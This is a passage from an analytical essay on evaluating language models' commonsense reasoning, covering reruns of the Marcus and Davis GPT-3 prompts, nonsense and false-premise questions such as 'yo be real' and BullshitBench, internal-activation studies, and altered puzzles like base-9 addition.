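Choosing prompts because a model failed them creates a similar problem. Imagine a model that never changes and has a 45% chance of success on every prompt. If we run it once, keep only the failures and run those again, it will get about 45% of them right. The score on those prompts rises from zero only because we sampled the model a second time. No prompt can show a decline, because we discarded all the ones the model got right the first time.

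With six retries, the probability that this unchanged model gets at least four right is

P = 15 × 0.45⁴ × 0.55² + 6 × 0.45⁵ × 0.55 + 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.26

Alexander's four clear successes would therefore be unremarkable if each retry had a 45% chance of success. But that was the overall success rate in the 2020 tests, and a prompt that has already failed once is probably harder than average. The list that Marcus and Davis published allows a better estimate, because most prompts ran at two settings. Of the first 136 runs listed, 59 were failures whose prompt also ran at the other setting, and 20 of those other runs succeeded. A 34% chance per retry lowers the probability of four or more successes to 11%. Even 34% may be too high, because at least four of Alexander's six prompts had failed at temperature 0, and only 3 of the 22 failures at that setting succeeded at the other one.

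So chance could explain his result, though not especially well. A more specific objection is that, according to the list, two of the four prompts that Alexander found repaired had already succeeded in 2020 at the other setting. In the old GPT-3's continuations, the dining table was also taken apart, and there was a plausible reason not to stir lemonade with a cigarette. That leaves the grape juice and dry cleaner's prompts as possible gains. The dry cleaner's prompt is the more impressive of the two because GPT-2 had failed it as well, as Marcus and Davis mentioned in their 2020 article.

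### All eighty prompts

Within days, the original testers, Davis and Marcus, ran the whole set again on text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports one run for each of 80 prompts, at the default temperature of 0.7. The table shows their count beside the 2020 results and also breaks down the 2020 runs by setting.

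| Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, both settings | 71 of 157 | 45% |
| 2020, temperature 0 | 48 of 82 | 59% |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 23 of 75 | 31% |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 40 of 80 | 50% |

Of the other 40 runs in 2022, Davis and Marcus marked 32 as failures and 8 as flawed. They compare 50% with 45% and conclude that there was only a slight improvement. The standard error of that difference is

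√(0.45 × 0.55/157 + 0.50 × 0.50/80) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points, so the numbers fit anything from a moderate decline to a gain of 18 points. The formula treats the runs as independent. They weren't, because the same prompts recur in both years and most of them appear twice in 2020, so this is only a rough guide.

The 45% also combines results from two settings, only one of which resembles the 2022 setting. The 2022 success rate was 19 points higher than in the 2020 runs at temperature 0.7, with a standard error of about 8, and 9 points lower than in the 2020 runs at temperature 0. The "slight improvement" is an average of these two differences. The settings are more similar in the comparison at 0.7, although the 2020 runs also used a narrower choice of tokens and a penalty for repetition. That comparison suggests that the model had improved a good deal more than the average implies.

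The marking had become stricter too. In 2020, Marcus and Davis did not penalize GPT-3 for repeating the prompt. In 2022, they marked a story about a theatre seat as flawed, apparently because the model had written it out twice. The newer answers were also often longer, which gave the model more chances to make mistakes. In one story, Grace has to give up her dog because Katie is severely allergic to it. The 2022 model had Tessa adopt the dog, which is the natural ending, and the answer would have passed if it had stopped there. But the model added that the dog and Katie "have been best friends ever since", which doesn't fit with Katie's allergy.

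The newer model also gave more sensible endings for the four liquids mixed into cranberry juice. The drinker spits out the bleach and the lubricant, while the grape juice "will probably be fine", though it won't taste great. Only the suntan lotion ending is wrong, since the lotion has no effect on anyone who isn't allergic to it. The 2020 model's endings harmed the drinker every time at temperature 0, so the new results count against the idea that the newer model treats any odd addition to a drink as poison. They are weaker evidence against hypothesis A, because simple word association would also have predicted them.

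Some answers got worse. When six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. The newer model also failed the story about the Masonic lodge, which the old one had passed at both settings. Its answer correctly used the lodge to place you in Gloucester, but then told you to continue north, although the hotel keeper had said that reaching Gloucester means you have gone too far. Results on counting problems were still mixed. The newer model named all three people left at the party, including George, who was missing from the 2020 answer, but it counted 16 trophies on a shelf that should hold 11.

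Davis and Marcus reasonably conclude from this that developers release a model if it is better on average by whatever measure they care about, and that nobody checks whether it still solves everything the last one solved. But a single output sampled at temperature 0.7 is equally weak evidence of decline and of progress. The model might have given seven as the number of frogs on the next attempt. A single run is better evidence about the 2022 model than about its predecessor, because the 2022 model's answers varied less. When Alexander and then Davis and Marcus ran the bathing suit story on it, the first 15 words of the two continuations differed only in "court attire" and "attire for court".

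### Had the models seen the answers?

In 2023 one of Alexander's readers gave all fifteen of his prompts to GPT-4 and reported that it got every one right. Chance can't explain that, since a model with a 50% chance on each prompt would get all fifteen right only about once in 33,000 attempts. But GPT-4 could still fail a fair number of other prompts, because a model that gets 82% of such prompts right would get fifteen in a row about 5% of the time.

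A more serious worry is contamination, meaning that the training data may have included the prompts or discussion of them. By 2023 the prompts had been on the web for up to three years, and many people had argued about them. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus had already relayed the suggestion that OpenAI might have added his examples to its training data, which it keeps secret.

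Reading about a failure might not help a model avoid it. Most pages that quote the grape juice prompt follow it with "You are now dead", so a model that merely reproduced what came next would give the same wrong ending. To learn the right answer from such a page, it would have to recognize that the writer is mocking the ending, which it couldn't do under hypothesis A. But some pages do include better answers. In the notes published with their 2020 results, Marcus and Davis suggest tipping the dining table on its side or taking off its legs, and Alexander's post includes a set of correct continuations with tick marks beside them.

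The economist Gary Smith also suspected that people at OpenAI were correcting answers by hand. He had published some of GPT-3's sillier replies in early 2022. On 18 March he asked it repeatedly whether he should use random numbers to grade his students, and each time the answer was that it depended on various factors. The next day the answer was always no. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to help train the model, and Smith concluded that they were writing in better answers overnight. A company spokesperson denied that anyone edited the replies. Someone else then tried the same questions and found that the first day's answers matched text-davinci-001 and the second day's matched text-davinci-002. Smith had probably switched models without noticing, and he withdrew the claim.

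A better check on both suspicions is to change the prompts. If a model has memorised an answer, or someone has patched it in, the model should fail again on a new problem of the same kind. Alexander says he tried a similar example alongside each of his prompts and found no sign of special treatment, though he doesn't print these examples. The reader who tested GPT-4 reworded a couple of the prompts, and it did just as well.

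The most useful evidence of this sort comes from *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022), which collects trials that Davis describes as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He mentions that he left out about ten examples based on a story in which Alexander points out a cat to Chloe, because the model answered them correctly. In 2020 GPT-3 had failed that story at both settings, once by claiming that Chloe didn't know Alexander had seen the cat. If the omitted examples differed from the original as much as Davis's other variations do, the model had learned something more general than one corrected answer.

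The trials that Davis did print show that the improvement was uneven. In one, Sally's cow died yesterday, and the question is when it will be alive again. The prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", a phrase that had recently improved GPT-3's scores on reasoning tests. The model's answer included a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow. This could have referred to a replacement, so Davis asked about "that exact same cow", and the answer was again about nine months. Yet when he asked whether the cow would ever be alive again, the answer was that it never would. He also asked how much milk the dead cow would give next week. The answer was that "logically" there would be none, and that "mathematically" there would be 49 gallons.

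The model could evidently state that dead cows stay dead, but it failed to use that fact when the question assumed the opposite or when the prompt contained numbers to multiply. Testing it on a fixed list of prompts, with one wording per question, would have suggested that it either knew the fact or didn't, depending on the wording.

### Size or further training?

The full title of Alexander's post is *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, and he describes the model he used as a bigger version of GPT-3. Whatever its size, it also differed from the GPT-3 of 2020 because it was instruction-tuned with the help of the 40 contractors, which is why Marcus calls it InstructGPT. Marcus explains the progress by saying that newer models have "primarily" seen more text, with some reinforcement learning to keep them in check. Neither man had a comparison that could separate the effects of size, text and further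 training.

The answers show signs of the tuning. In several of the restaurant stories, the 2022 model finishes the sentence about the soup, then stops telling the story and recommends asking the waiter for a spoon. Davis and Marcus marked one of these answers wrong only because it went on to suggest a fork. The model follows the bleach story with a paragraph on the symptoms of bleach poisoning. A base model might do this occasionally, but a model that has learned to treat every prompt as a request for help will do it often.

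The drinker in the grape juice story may survive in a later model's continuation even if the model has learned nothing new about grape juice. Further training may have led the model to treat the story as a question about whether the drink is safe, which would make the hints of poison matter less. So we can't credit the improvement to a larger network or to more text.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run all 80 prompts several times, at the same temperature, on both a base model and an instruction-tuned version of it. If only the tuned version had the drinker survive, the further training would be the cause. Neither the reruns nor the GPT-4 test included this comparison. The GPT-4 test also began with an instruction to complete the prompts concisely, which again indicated what kind of task it was.

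### What does repeated repair show?

Alexander describes a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require real intelligence, the next model does those tasks, and Marcus finds new ones. Alexander concludes only that none of Marcus's examples identifies what models lack, because later models succeed at each one within a year or two. He grants that fixing a failure doesn't show intelligence. ELIZA, the simple chatbot of the 1960s, would greet you afresh if you typed "Hello" in the middle of a long conversation, and a second version could have fixed that while still having little or no intelligence.

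Marcus accepts that newer models are more likely to get any given example right, but he sees "zero qualitative change". He considers the examples samples of broader weaknesses in physical, biological and social reasoning, and says new ones are still easy to find. He and Davis had tested GPT-3 through other people's accounts, so they never expected every example to hold up.

Alexander and Marcus are mostly talking about different prompts. Alexander looks at old prompts, which new models tend to pass, while Marcus writes new ones until a model fails. Both could be right for decades, because developers can probably fix the failures on any finite list, and a critic who keeps searching will find a failure in any imperfect system.

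How many attempts a critic needs to find a failure is more informative. Marcus wrote that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs where one had been enough, and that there might be fewer glaring errors per attempt. Both can be measured. If finding a failure took two attempts with one model and two thousand with its successor, "zero qualitative change" would be hard to defend. But nobody in this exchange counted attempts. Marcus and Davis had no record of the prompts they discarded in 2020, and Davis omitted an unstated number of successes from his later trials.

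In 2021 another sceptic, nost, predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and that it would only become easier to get text out of them that sounds like the product of abstract reasoning. This view is hard to maintain for problems with a definite answer. If 38 of 60 potential jurors go home, 22 remain, and we have no particular reason to expect that number in a passage that only sounds like arithmetic. A model that reliably solves new problems of this kind must be doing something that works, whatever we call it.

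Alexander replied to Marcus that he thinks brains begin by predicting simple patterns and build up layers of more abstract ones, and that some of the deepest layers end up working like logic or like a model of the world. On this view, hypothesis B would turn into hypothesis C in a system with enough capacity. Marcus expects C to require components that prediction doesn't supply, such as a long-term memory for storing, retrieving and comparing propositions. Both men therefore expect larger models to answer more prompts correctly, so correct answers to prompts that earlier models failed can't show which of them is right.

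In the same reply, Alexander reported giving the fifteen questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% (11 points) against GPT-3's 63% (9.5 points). He argued that she isn't missing the part of the brain that models the world, and is only worse at using it than an adult. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), objects that human weaknesses are irrelevant, because building a machine that makes arithmetic errors shouldn't entitle anyone to claim it is generally intelligent. That objection is fair if the question is whether companies are close to building a generally intelligent machine, but less fair if the question is what a language model has learned. One child is a tiny sample, but she is the only person in the exchange reported to have answered the same prompts. If someone with a working model of the world misses four questions out of fifteen, then missing five or six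 is poor evidence that GPT-3 has no such model.

Marcus also complained that Alexander had made him sound too certain. He regards the failures as evidence that researchers should consider other approaches, and says he never claimed they were proof. He cited BIG-bench, a collection of tests on which larger models improved at many tasks but not at others. He gave a 90% chance that general intelligence will need some fundamentally new approach, and an 80% chance that it will need to manipulate symbols. Alexander gave 60% and 34%, and Marcus accepted his bets on both questions.

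These questions will be hard to settle with later models. Marcus would count it as a new approach if a language model became one component of a larger system with a symbolic memory. He also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters, but only if that model was like GPT-3 with "no extra bells and whistles, just bigger". Developers have not kept to that condition, because they trained the models that followed on human ratings, and later ones on graded solutions to problems as well. Even if such a model passed every test Marcus has proposed, it would remain unclear whether size and text alone would have been enough.

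## Questions that make no sense

Marcus and Davis wrote stories for GPT-3 that had sensible continuations. Other people have asked models questions that have no right answer, to see whether the models would point this out. People can tell without being warned that a question about the day Egypt crossed a bridge makes no sense, so a model that answers with a date seems not to know what Egypt is.

### How many eyes does the sun have?

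In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) began his sessions with OpenAI's default prompt for question answering, which consists of five ordinary questions with correct answers. When he asked how many eyes various things have, GPT-3 answered two for a giraffe, two for his foot, eight for a spider, and one each for the sun and a blade of grass. It gave three as the number of bonks in a quoit, and two as the number of rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

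Some of Lacker's other questions contained a false presupposition, which means they took something untrue for granted. He asked who was president of the United States in 1700, 1650, 1620 and 1600, and GPT-3 named William Penn, Richard Bennett, James I and Elizabeth I. Lacker calls these good guesses, because all four ruled something connected with the later United States at around that time. The answers are also hard to explain by hypothesis A alone, since very few writers can have called Elizabeth I a president. GPT-3 seems to have used a more general pattern of naming whoever was in charge in the year given.

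*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022) includes nine questions that Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, and his colleague David Bender put to GPT-3. Asked "When was Egypt transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge?", GPT-3 answered October 13, 2017. It also said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a violin will break into four parts if a jelly bean lands on it. Hofstadter calls the answers "cluelessly clueless" because, he says, GPT-3 has no idea that it has no idea what it is saying. He thinks no concepts lie behind the answers, only a vast amount of absorbed text. He says GPT-3 "just starts babbling randomly" when that text contains nothing relevant to a question, such as one about a grain of salt falling on the Andromeda galaxy.

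The answers aren't random, though. GPT-3 gave a date when asked for a date, a number when asked for a number, and breakfast food for the eggs. If Hofstadter is right that the training text contains nothing about such events, his examples are decent evidence for hypothesis B, for the same reason as the grape juice ending. They count against C, at least for these subjects, because a model that represented Egypt as a country and used that representation should have treated the question as strange.

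It is harder to say how strongly these examples count, because the article doesn't give the settings Hofstadter and Bender used or the number of questions they tried. One of the nine questions is also not nonsense. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, which more or less has an answer, since a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole way from France to England through the Channel Tunnel in 2015. GPT-3's answer of 18 hours and 33 minutes was still wrong.

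### "Yo be real"

Lacker had warned that GPT-3's behaviour can change drastically with the prompt, and that his prompt contained no examples of nonsense. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon wrote a prompt that included two nonsense questions as examples. Its preamble described a conversation with a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 now said "yo be real" instead of giving a number. Cammarata said that GPT-3 is "not trying to be right", only to complete the text as the AI in the conversation would.

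Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky. So Arram Sabeti (2020) ran a larger test at temperature 0 in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. His prompt had more examples, about a third of them nonsense, and he put each question after the same prompt so earlier answers could not influence later ones. He counted how often GPT-3 classified a question correctly, whether or not it then answered correctly.

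| Kind of question | Example | Right class |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | How many Pizza Huts are there in California? | 8 of 10 |
| Physically impossible | Can a bulldozer fit inside a breadbox? | 6 of 6 |
| Unknowable | What's Larry Page's gmail password? | 5 of 10 |
| Random characters | i43iiu3098w09fwjij4? | 2 of 2 |
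| Invented words | Who farpaored the galamoord? | 2 of 2 |
| Real words without meaning | Can you sneeze carpet jingle? | 5 of 5 |
| Category errors | How much does red weigh? | 5 of 6 |

In total, GPT-3 got 29 of 36 sensible questions and 14 of 15 nonsense questions right. The nonsense question it missed asked for the volume of a square, which people also ask by mistake. The score for common facts should be corrected to 9 of 10, because with the original prompt GPT-3 called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense. Sabeti then noticed that all his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and tried again.

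This mistake and two sets of questions that Sabeti left out of his totals show how GPT-3 was using the examples. In one set, he changed a detail of his nonsense questions to make them sensible. GPT-3 had answered "yo be real" when asked about the eyes of a foot and the kidneys of a pencil, but it said that a chicken has two eyes, a spider eight and a cow two kidneys. It got all five of these controls right, so it was not simply rejecting every question about kidneys. In the other set, he wrote sensible versions of the nonsense examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 called six of the eight nonsense. After an example about jumping from Hawaii on rainbows, it even rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", which people really ask. Including both sets lowers the share of sensible questions that GPT-3 recognised from 81% to 73% (36 of 49).

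The probabilities were also less decisive than the answers. With Cammarata's prompt, GPT-3 gave "yo" a 36% probability as the first token of its reply about the bonks. It gave 17.5% to "A", which led to "A quoit has two bonks". At a higher temperature, it would sometimes still have answered with a number.

In 2022 a user of the forum LessWrong called rictic tried the same idea in reply to Hofstadter. rictic gave text-davinci-002 no examples, only an instruction to say "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that really happened. A coin toss decided whether the next question would be sensible. In a single attempt, the model separated Hofstadter and Bender's questions from ordinary ones. Slides from the National Academies, which cite a 2023 paper by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, show a similar result with a preamble that sets "Nonsense" as the reply to nonsense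 questions. GPT-3 gave that reply to the questions about moving the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt and walking across the Channel.

### Nonsensical, or only unusual?

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was distinguishing common questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. Nobody had ever asked about moving Egypt, so a model that responds "yo be real" to anything unfamiliar would pass rictic's test. He predicted that GPT-3 would also give this reply to questions that are odd but meaningful. He also pointed out that "yo be real" is a natural reply to a question that nobody could be expected to answer or would care about.

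To separate questions GPT-3 couldn't answer from nonsense questions, Davis told it to give the answer if it knew it, say "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it didn't know the answer, and say "yo be real" if the question was nonsense. He gave one example of each and printed every question he ran with this prompt. GPT-3 called three meaningful questions nonsense. One was whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system (there are nine muses and eight planets). Another was whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand, which anyone who has visited a museum in New York can answer.

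GPT-3 also replied "I don't know" to many easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When it did answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that, on a very small sample, GPT-3 seemed to tell the three categories apart better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

Davis's transcript contains some evidence against his suspicion that GPT-3 calls any unusual question nonsense. GPT-3 said it didn't know the name of the prophet Amos's mother, but it said "yo be real" when Davis asked what Amos's pet lobster was called. Both questions are unusual, but only the second is absurd. Davis also reran some of the questions with rictic's prompt, which doesn't mention "I don't know". GPT-3 now gave wrong answers where it had previously said that it didn't know. If it called every unusual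 question nonsense, it should have said "yo be real" to these as well, since the prompt offered no other way to decline.

Still, the three mistakes are what Davis predicted, and other people found more. One tester who used rictic's prompt asked for the names of President Warren Harding's great-grandparents and got "yo be real", while another got two plausible but wrong names. GPT-3's replies to such questions varied from one sample to the next.

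A better test would vary separately how unusual a question is and whether it makes sense. Davis added unusual questions that make sense, but familiar nonsense would be just as useful. "What is the sound of one hand clapping?" is a common question with no ordinary answer, so a model that detects only unusual wording should treat it as a normal question. The closest example in Sabeti's post is a slightly altered version of Chomsky's nonsense sentence about colourless green ideas. GPT-3 responded "yo be real", but by a narrower margin than for the question about bonks. That would make sense if familiarity played some part, though one example is very little evidence.

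### How much evidence the preamble replaces

One reader of rictic's post objected that the preamble makes the task far easier, because it tells the model to expect nonsense. The objection uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds of nonsense after reading the question = odds before × P(question's features | nonsense) / P(question's features | sensible)

The last fraction is the strength of the evidence in the question itself. Suppose that in ordinary text one question in 10,000 is nonsense, so the odds beforehand are 1 to 9,999. To be 80% confident that a question is nonsense, a model needs odds of 4 to 1. The evidence must therefore favour nonsense by a factor of

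4 × 9,999 ≈ 40,000

If a preamble announces that some questions will be nonsense, the model might start from a one-in-three probability that a question is nonsense, or odds of 1 to 2. A factor of 4 × 2 = 8 is then enough to raise the odds to 4 to 1. Both starting figures are guesses, but a third is close to the share of nonsense among Sabeti's examples.

A model can reach a factor of 8 without much understanding. Questions are more likely to be nonsense if they mix words from distant subjects, such as "Obama" and "prime number", or contain a pair of words that rarely occur together, such as "transport" and "Egypt". If each of these clues were three times as common in nonsense as in sensible questions, and the clues were independent, two of them would give a factor of 9, but reaching 40,000 would take ten. Someone who knows how big Egypt is gets past 40,000 at once without such clues. This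 argument implies that Hofstadter was right to ask his questions without warning, and that the success of "yo be real" is weak evidence about whether GPT-3 has the concepts he had in mind.

Sabeti's counts allow a rough check. GPT-3 said "yo be real" to 14 of 15 nonsense questions and to 7 of 36 sensible ones, so its reply favoured nonsense by a factor of

(14/15) / (7/36) = 4.8

Without the unknowable questions, the factor is about 12, roughly what the easy version of the task requires. This doesn't show that GPT-3 was incapable of more, because the prompt encouraged it to say "yo be real" on weak evidence, and a test with only 36 sensible questions could never demonstrate a factor of 40,000. To reach that factor, GPT-3 would have to catch as much nonsense as before while rejecting no more than about one sensible question in 43,000.

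The argument is sound as a judgement on the successes. As a defence of Hofstadter's conclusion it leaves something out, because a predictor that recognises nonsense may still not say so. Roughly,

P(objection) = P(question is nonsense) × P(this answerer objects | nonsense)

In Lacker's prompt, the answerer replies earnestly to all five questions. Suppose GPT-3 assigned a 99% probability to the question about the sun's eyes being nonsense, but only a 10% probability to an answerer like this one objecting to a nonsense question. The probability of an objection would be about 10%, and at temperature 0 GPT-3 would answer every time as if the sun had an eye. Its performance would then understate its competence. A silly answer also makes the next answer in the same session more likely to be silly.

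People often object to absurd questions, and a good predictor of human text has to notice when they would. This is less true on a page where someone has answered every question so far in the same flat tone.

The preamble changes both probabilities, so its success doesn't show which one had kept GPT-3 from objecting. Researchers could test this with a prompt that permits the answer "yo be real" but keeps nonsense rare, for instance by including two hundred ordinary questions and one absurd one. If GPT-3 still caught the next absurd question and accepted nearly all the ordinary ones, then it had previously lacked permission to object, not the ability to recognise nonsense.

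### False premises in newer models

Hofstadter changed many of his views within about a year, though not because of these questions. In a June 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he says that some of his core beliefs are collapsing and that AI systems may very soon be far more intelligent than people. He had never thought that "deep thinking" could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. However, in a later letter to a reader, which Marcus reprints in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he finds no genuine thinking in passages where models discuss their own consciousness, "just words being thrown about in a glib fashion". He does not return to the question about Egypt and the bridge in either text.

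By the end of 2022, users were reporting that ChatGPT handled his published questions without any preamble. This is weak evidence, because the questions had been in print for months. *MultiHoax* (2025) observes that early tests used obvious falsehoods, which older models struggled with and recent ones handle easily. Its own questions hide the false premise in a chain of several facts, so a model has to work through the chain to find the mistake.

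Nonsense that sounds technical remained difficult for longer. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, asks 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Ashita Orbis quotes one in *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*: "Explain the principle of pyloric resonance frequency calibration in database architectures under heavy load." (The pylorus is the lower end of the stomach.) The request looks like ordinary work, with no hint that anything might be wrong. Three other models grade each reply from 0 (accepts the nonsense) to 2 (clearly rejects it). According to Arena, a site that compares models, the graders agree about 80% of the time.

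The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time. Late that year, Anthropic's new Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time. Other companies' models did not improve as quickly. In May 2026, Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* added OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On an older set of 55 general questions, the model clearly rejected only 8 and accepted 27.

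Arena suggests that particular training choices explain Anthropic's lead. That seems plausible, since the competing companies all use next-token prediction, which therefore can't easily explain a large gap between them. But training could have made the Claude models better at recognising nonsense or just more likely to object. The score doesn't distinguish these, because every question on the test is nonsense and a model that objected to everything would get full marks. The test needs sensible questions as controls, of the kind Sabeti tried, such as a real question about databases in equally heavy jargon.

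A model that readily objects to nonsense can also reject sensible questions, and most real questions are sensible. If GPT-3 with Sabeti's prompt were given 1,000 questions, ten of them nonsense, then at the rates he found it would catch about nine of the ten and reject about 190 sensible ones. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on false presuppositions. These are much more common in many benchmarks than in people's real questions, and the benchmarks often don't measure how a method performs on normal questions. The usual method has a model list what a question presupposes and check each item. The paper finds that when the checking is weak, the model gets worse at answering ordinary questions.

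Reasoning models have more opportunity to check a question's premises before they answer, but they still often fail to challenge false ones. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote queries about health, science and general knowledge that assert a claim with varying degrees of force. Reasoning models were 2 to 11% more accurate than other models, but still left 26 to 42% of the false presuppositions unchallenged. Their replies also depended on how strongly the query expressed the claim. This is some evidence against the idea that the models simply check the claim against what they know, since a firmer tone doesn't change whether the claim is true.

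Whether a model corrects a false premise also depends on the kind of request. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) placed 300 false premises inside routine tasks. One task asks for a summary of the educational philosophy of Stanford University's current president, Elon Musk. The paper argues that a request like this leads models to carry out the task instead of making corrections they have the knowledge to make.

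### Moses on the ark

People let false presuppositions pass as well. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. This effect, called the Moses illusion, persists even when psychologists warn people that some questions will contain a mistake. It depends on how well the wrong name fits. Hardly anyone would accept Richard Nixon in the question, but Moses, like Noah, is an old man from the Bible whose story involves God and water.

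So someone can know a fact, read a question that contradicts it, and answer anyway. This means Hofstadter can't infer that a model doesn't know something just because it didn't object. But it does much less to excuse the answers he printed, because moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge is more like putting Nixon on the ark, the kind of mistake people catch. The illusion more closely matches the subtle falsehoods in recent tests. To compare models with people fairly, researchers would give both the same questions, using wrong names that vary in how similar they are to the right one. If a model's errors rose and fell with that similarity as people's do, they would be little evidence that the model lacks the facts.

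### Looking for the objection inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a question. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a test of Minerva-7B that combined 25 facts with five ways of asserting a falsehood about each, while the question and the invitation to correct the falsehood stayed the same. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly, and in 25 of those 29 cases the true answer was readable in its activations while it stated the false one. It went wrong on 18 of the 25 facts when the question presupposed the falsehood, but on only 3 under the wording that the paper calls a "false premise". It answered all 20 controls with true premises correctly.

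The facts were the same in both conditions, so ignorance can't explain the gap between 18 and 3. But being able to read the answer from a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model recognised the mistake in the question. In a question about the ark, "Noah" might be active inside a model merely because the name so often occurs near "ark", which is hypothesis A. Showing that the model had noticed a conflict would require finding a signal for the conflict itself and changing it to see whether the model then objects.

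*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, describes a similar experiment with unknown names instead of absurd questions. The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal features for being unable to answer, which are active by default, and that familiar names suppress them. The model says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

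This supports part of Davis's suspicion, since familiarity affects whether this model answers. It may also explain why the model sometimes answers a question whose parts are familiar and only their combination is absurd. Egypt and the Golden Gate Bridge are both famous, so a check on names alone would find nothing wrong. However, GPT-3, an older model with different training, invented answers about bonks and quoits just as readily.

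Other studies test Davis's question more directly by comparing sentences about improbable and impossible events. In 2025, James Michaelov and colleagues found that several models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, sometimes give a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from a brake than from an explorer. Only the explorer could write a ticket, but the word "brake" is associated with "car". In cases like these, the models' predictions follow word association rather than possibility, much as we would expect under hypothesis A.

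Michael Lepori and colleagues looked at models' internal activations instead in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, published the same year. They found directions in the activations that separate possible, impossible and nonsensical sentences more reliably than the sentences' probabilities do. Some models therefore carry information that distinguishes nonsense from the merely unusual, even where their word predictions don't clearly separate the two. This doesn't show whether a model uses that information when asked about Egypt and the bridge. Only OpenAI has had the access needed to find out for the version of GPT-3 that Hofstadter and Davis tested.

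## Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

A famous puzzle with one detail changed has a right answer, unlike a question about Egypt crossing a bridge, where people can disagree about what the model should have said. The original puzzle also serves as a control prompt, so researchers can compare how often a model solves each version instead of relying on a single wrong answer. If the versions need the same reasoning and differ mainly in how often they appear in text, the gap in accuracy measures how much the model relies on the familiar form.

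### A farmer with a bigger boat

In an old riddle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only the farmer and one of the three. The wolf will eat the goat if the farmer leaves them alone together, and the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. The farmer takes the goat over, returns alone, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns alone, and takes the goat over again.

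Now suppose the boat has room for the farmer and all three. The right answer is now one crossing, but the wording is almost identical to that of the famous riddle, whose answer is seven. A model that has learned only which phrases follow which (hypothesis A) should still answer seven. The altered riddle is easier than the original, so difficulty can't explain why a model would solve the original but fail this one.

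Another change keeps the difficulty the same. The boat is small again, but the wolf eats cabbages and ignores goats. The farmer now can't leave the cabbage with either animal, so the solution is the famous one with the goat and the cabbage swapped. If the farmer takes the goat across first, the wolf eats the cabbage.

### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of eleven tasks on which models did well. One was two-digit addition, which they switched from base 10 to base 9. In both bases, you add the columns from right to left and carry where necessary, but in base 9 a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, so 35 + 46 is 82 rather than 81.

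When GPT-4 worked step by step, it got 98.2% of 1,000 sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It probably had not ignored the instruction about the base, since it was right 90% of the time when the researchers asked it separately which number comes after a given base-9 number. A model that always added in base 10 would also have scored lower, at about 24% on randomly chosen sums, because it would be right only where no column reaches nine (45/81 × 28/64).

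Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, since its sums have more digits on average. By that reasoning base 8 should be harder still, but GPT-4 did better there, scoring 60.2%. It scored even higher in base 16, at 74.0%, although 9 is much closer to 10 than 16 is. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these appear more often in text, which seems to matter more for this task than similarity to base 10.

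The gap also shrank when the prompt included worked examples. With sixteen, GPT-4 reached 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. The examples didn't alter the network, and they covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sums, so GPT-4 must have applied a method that worked on new numbers.

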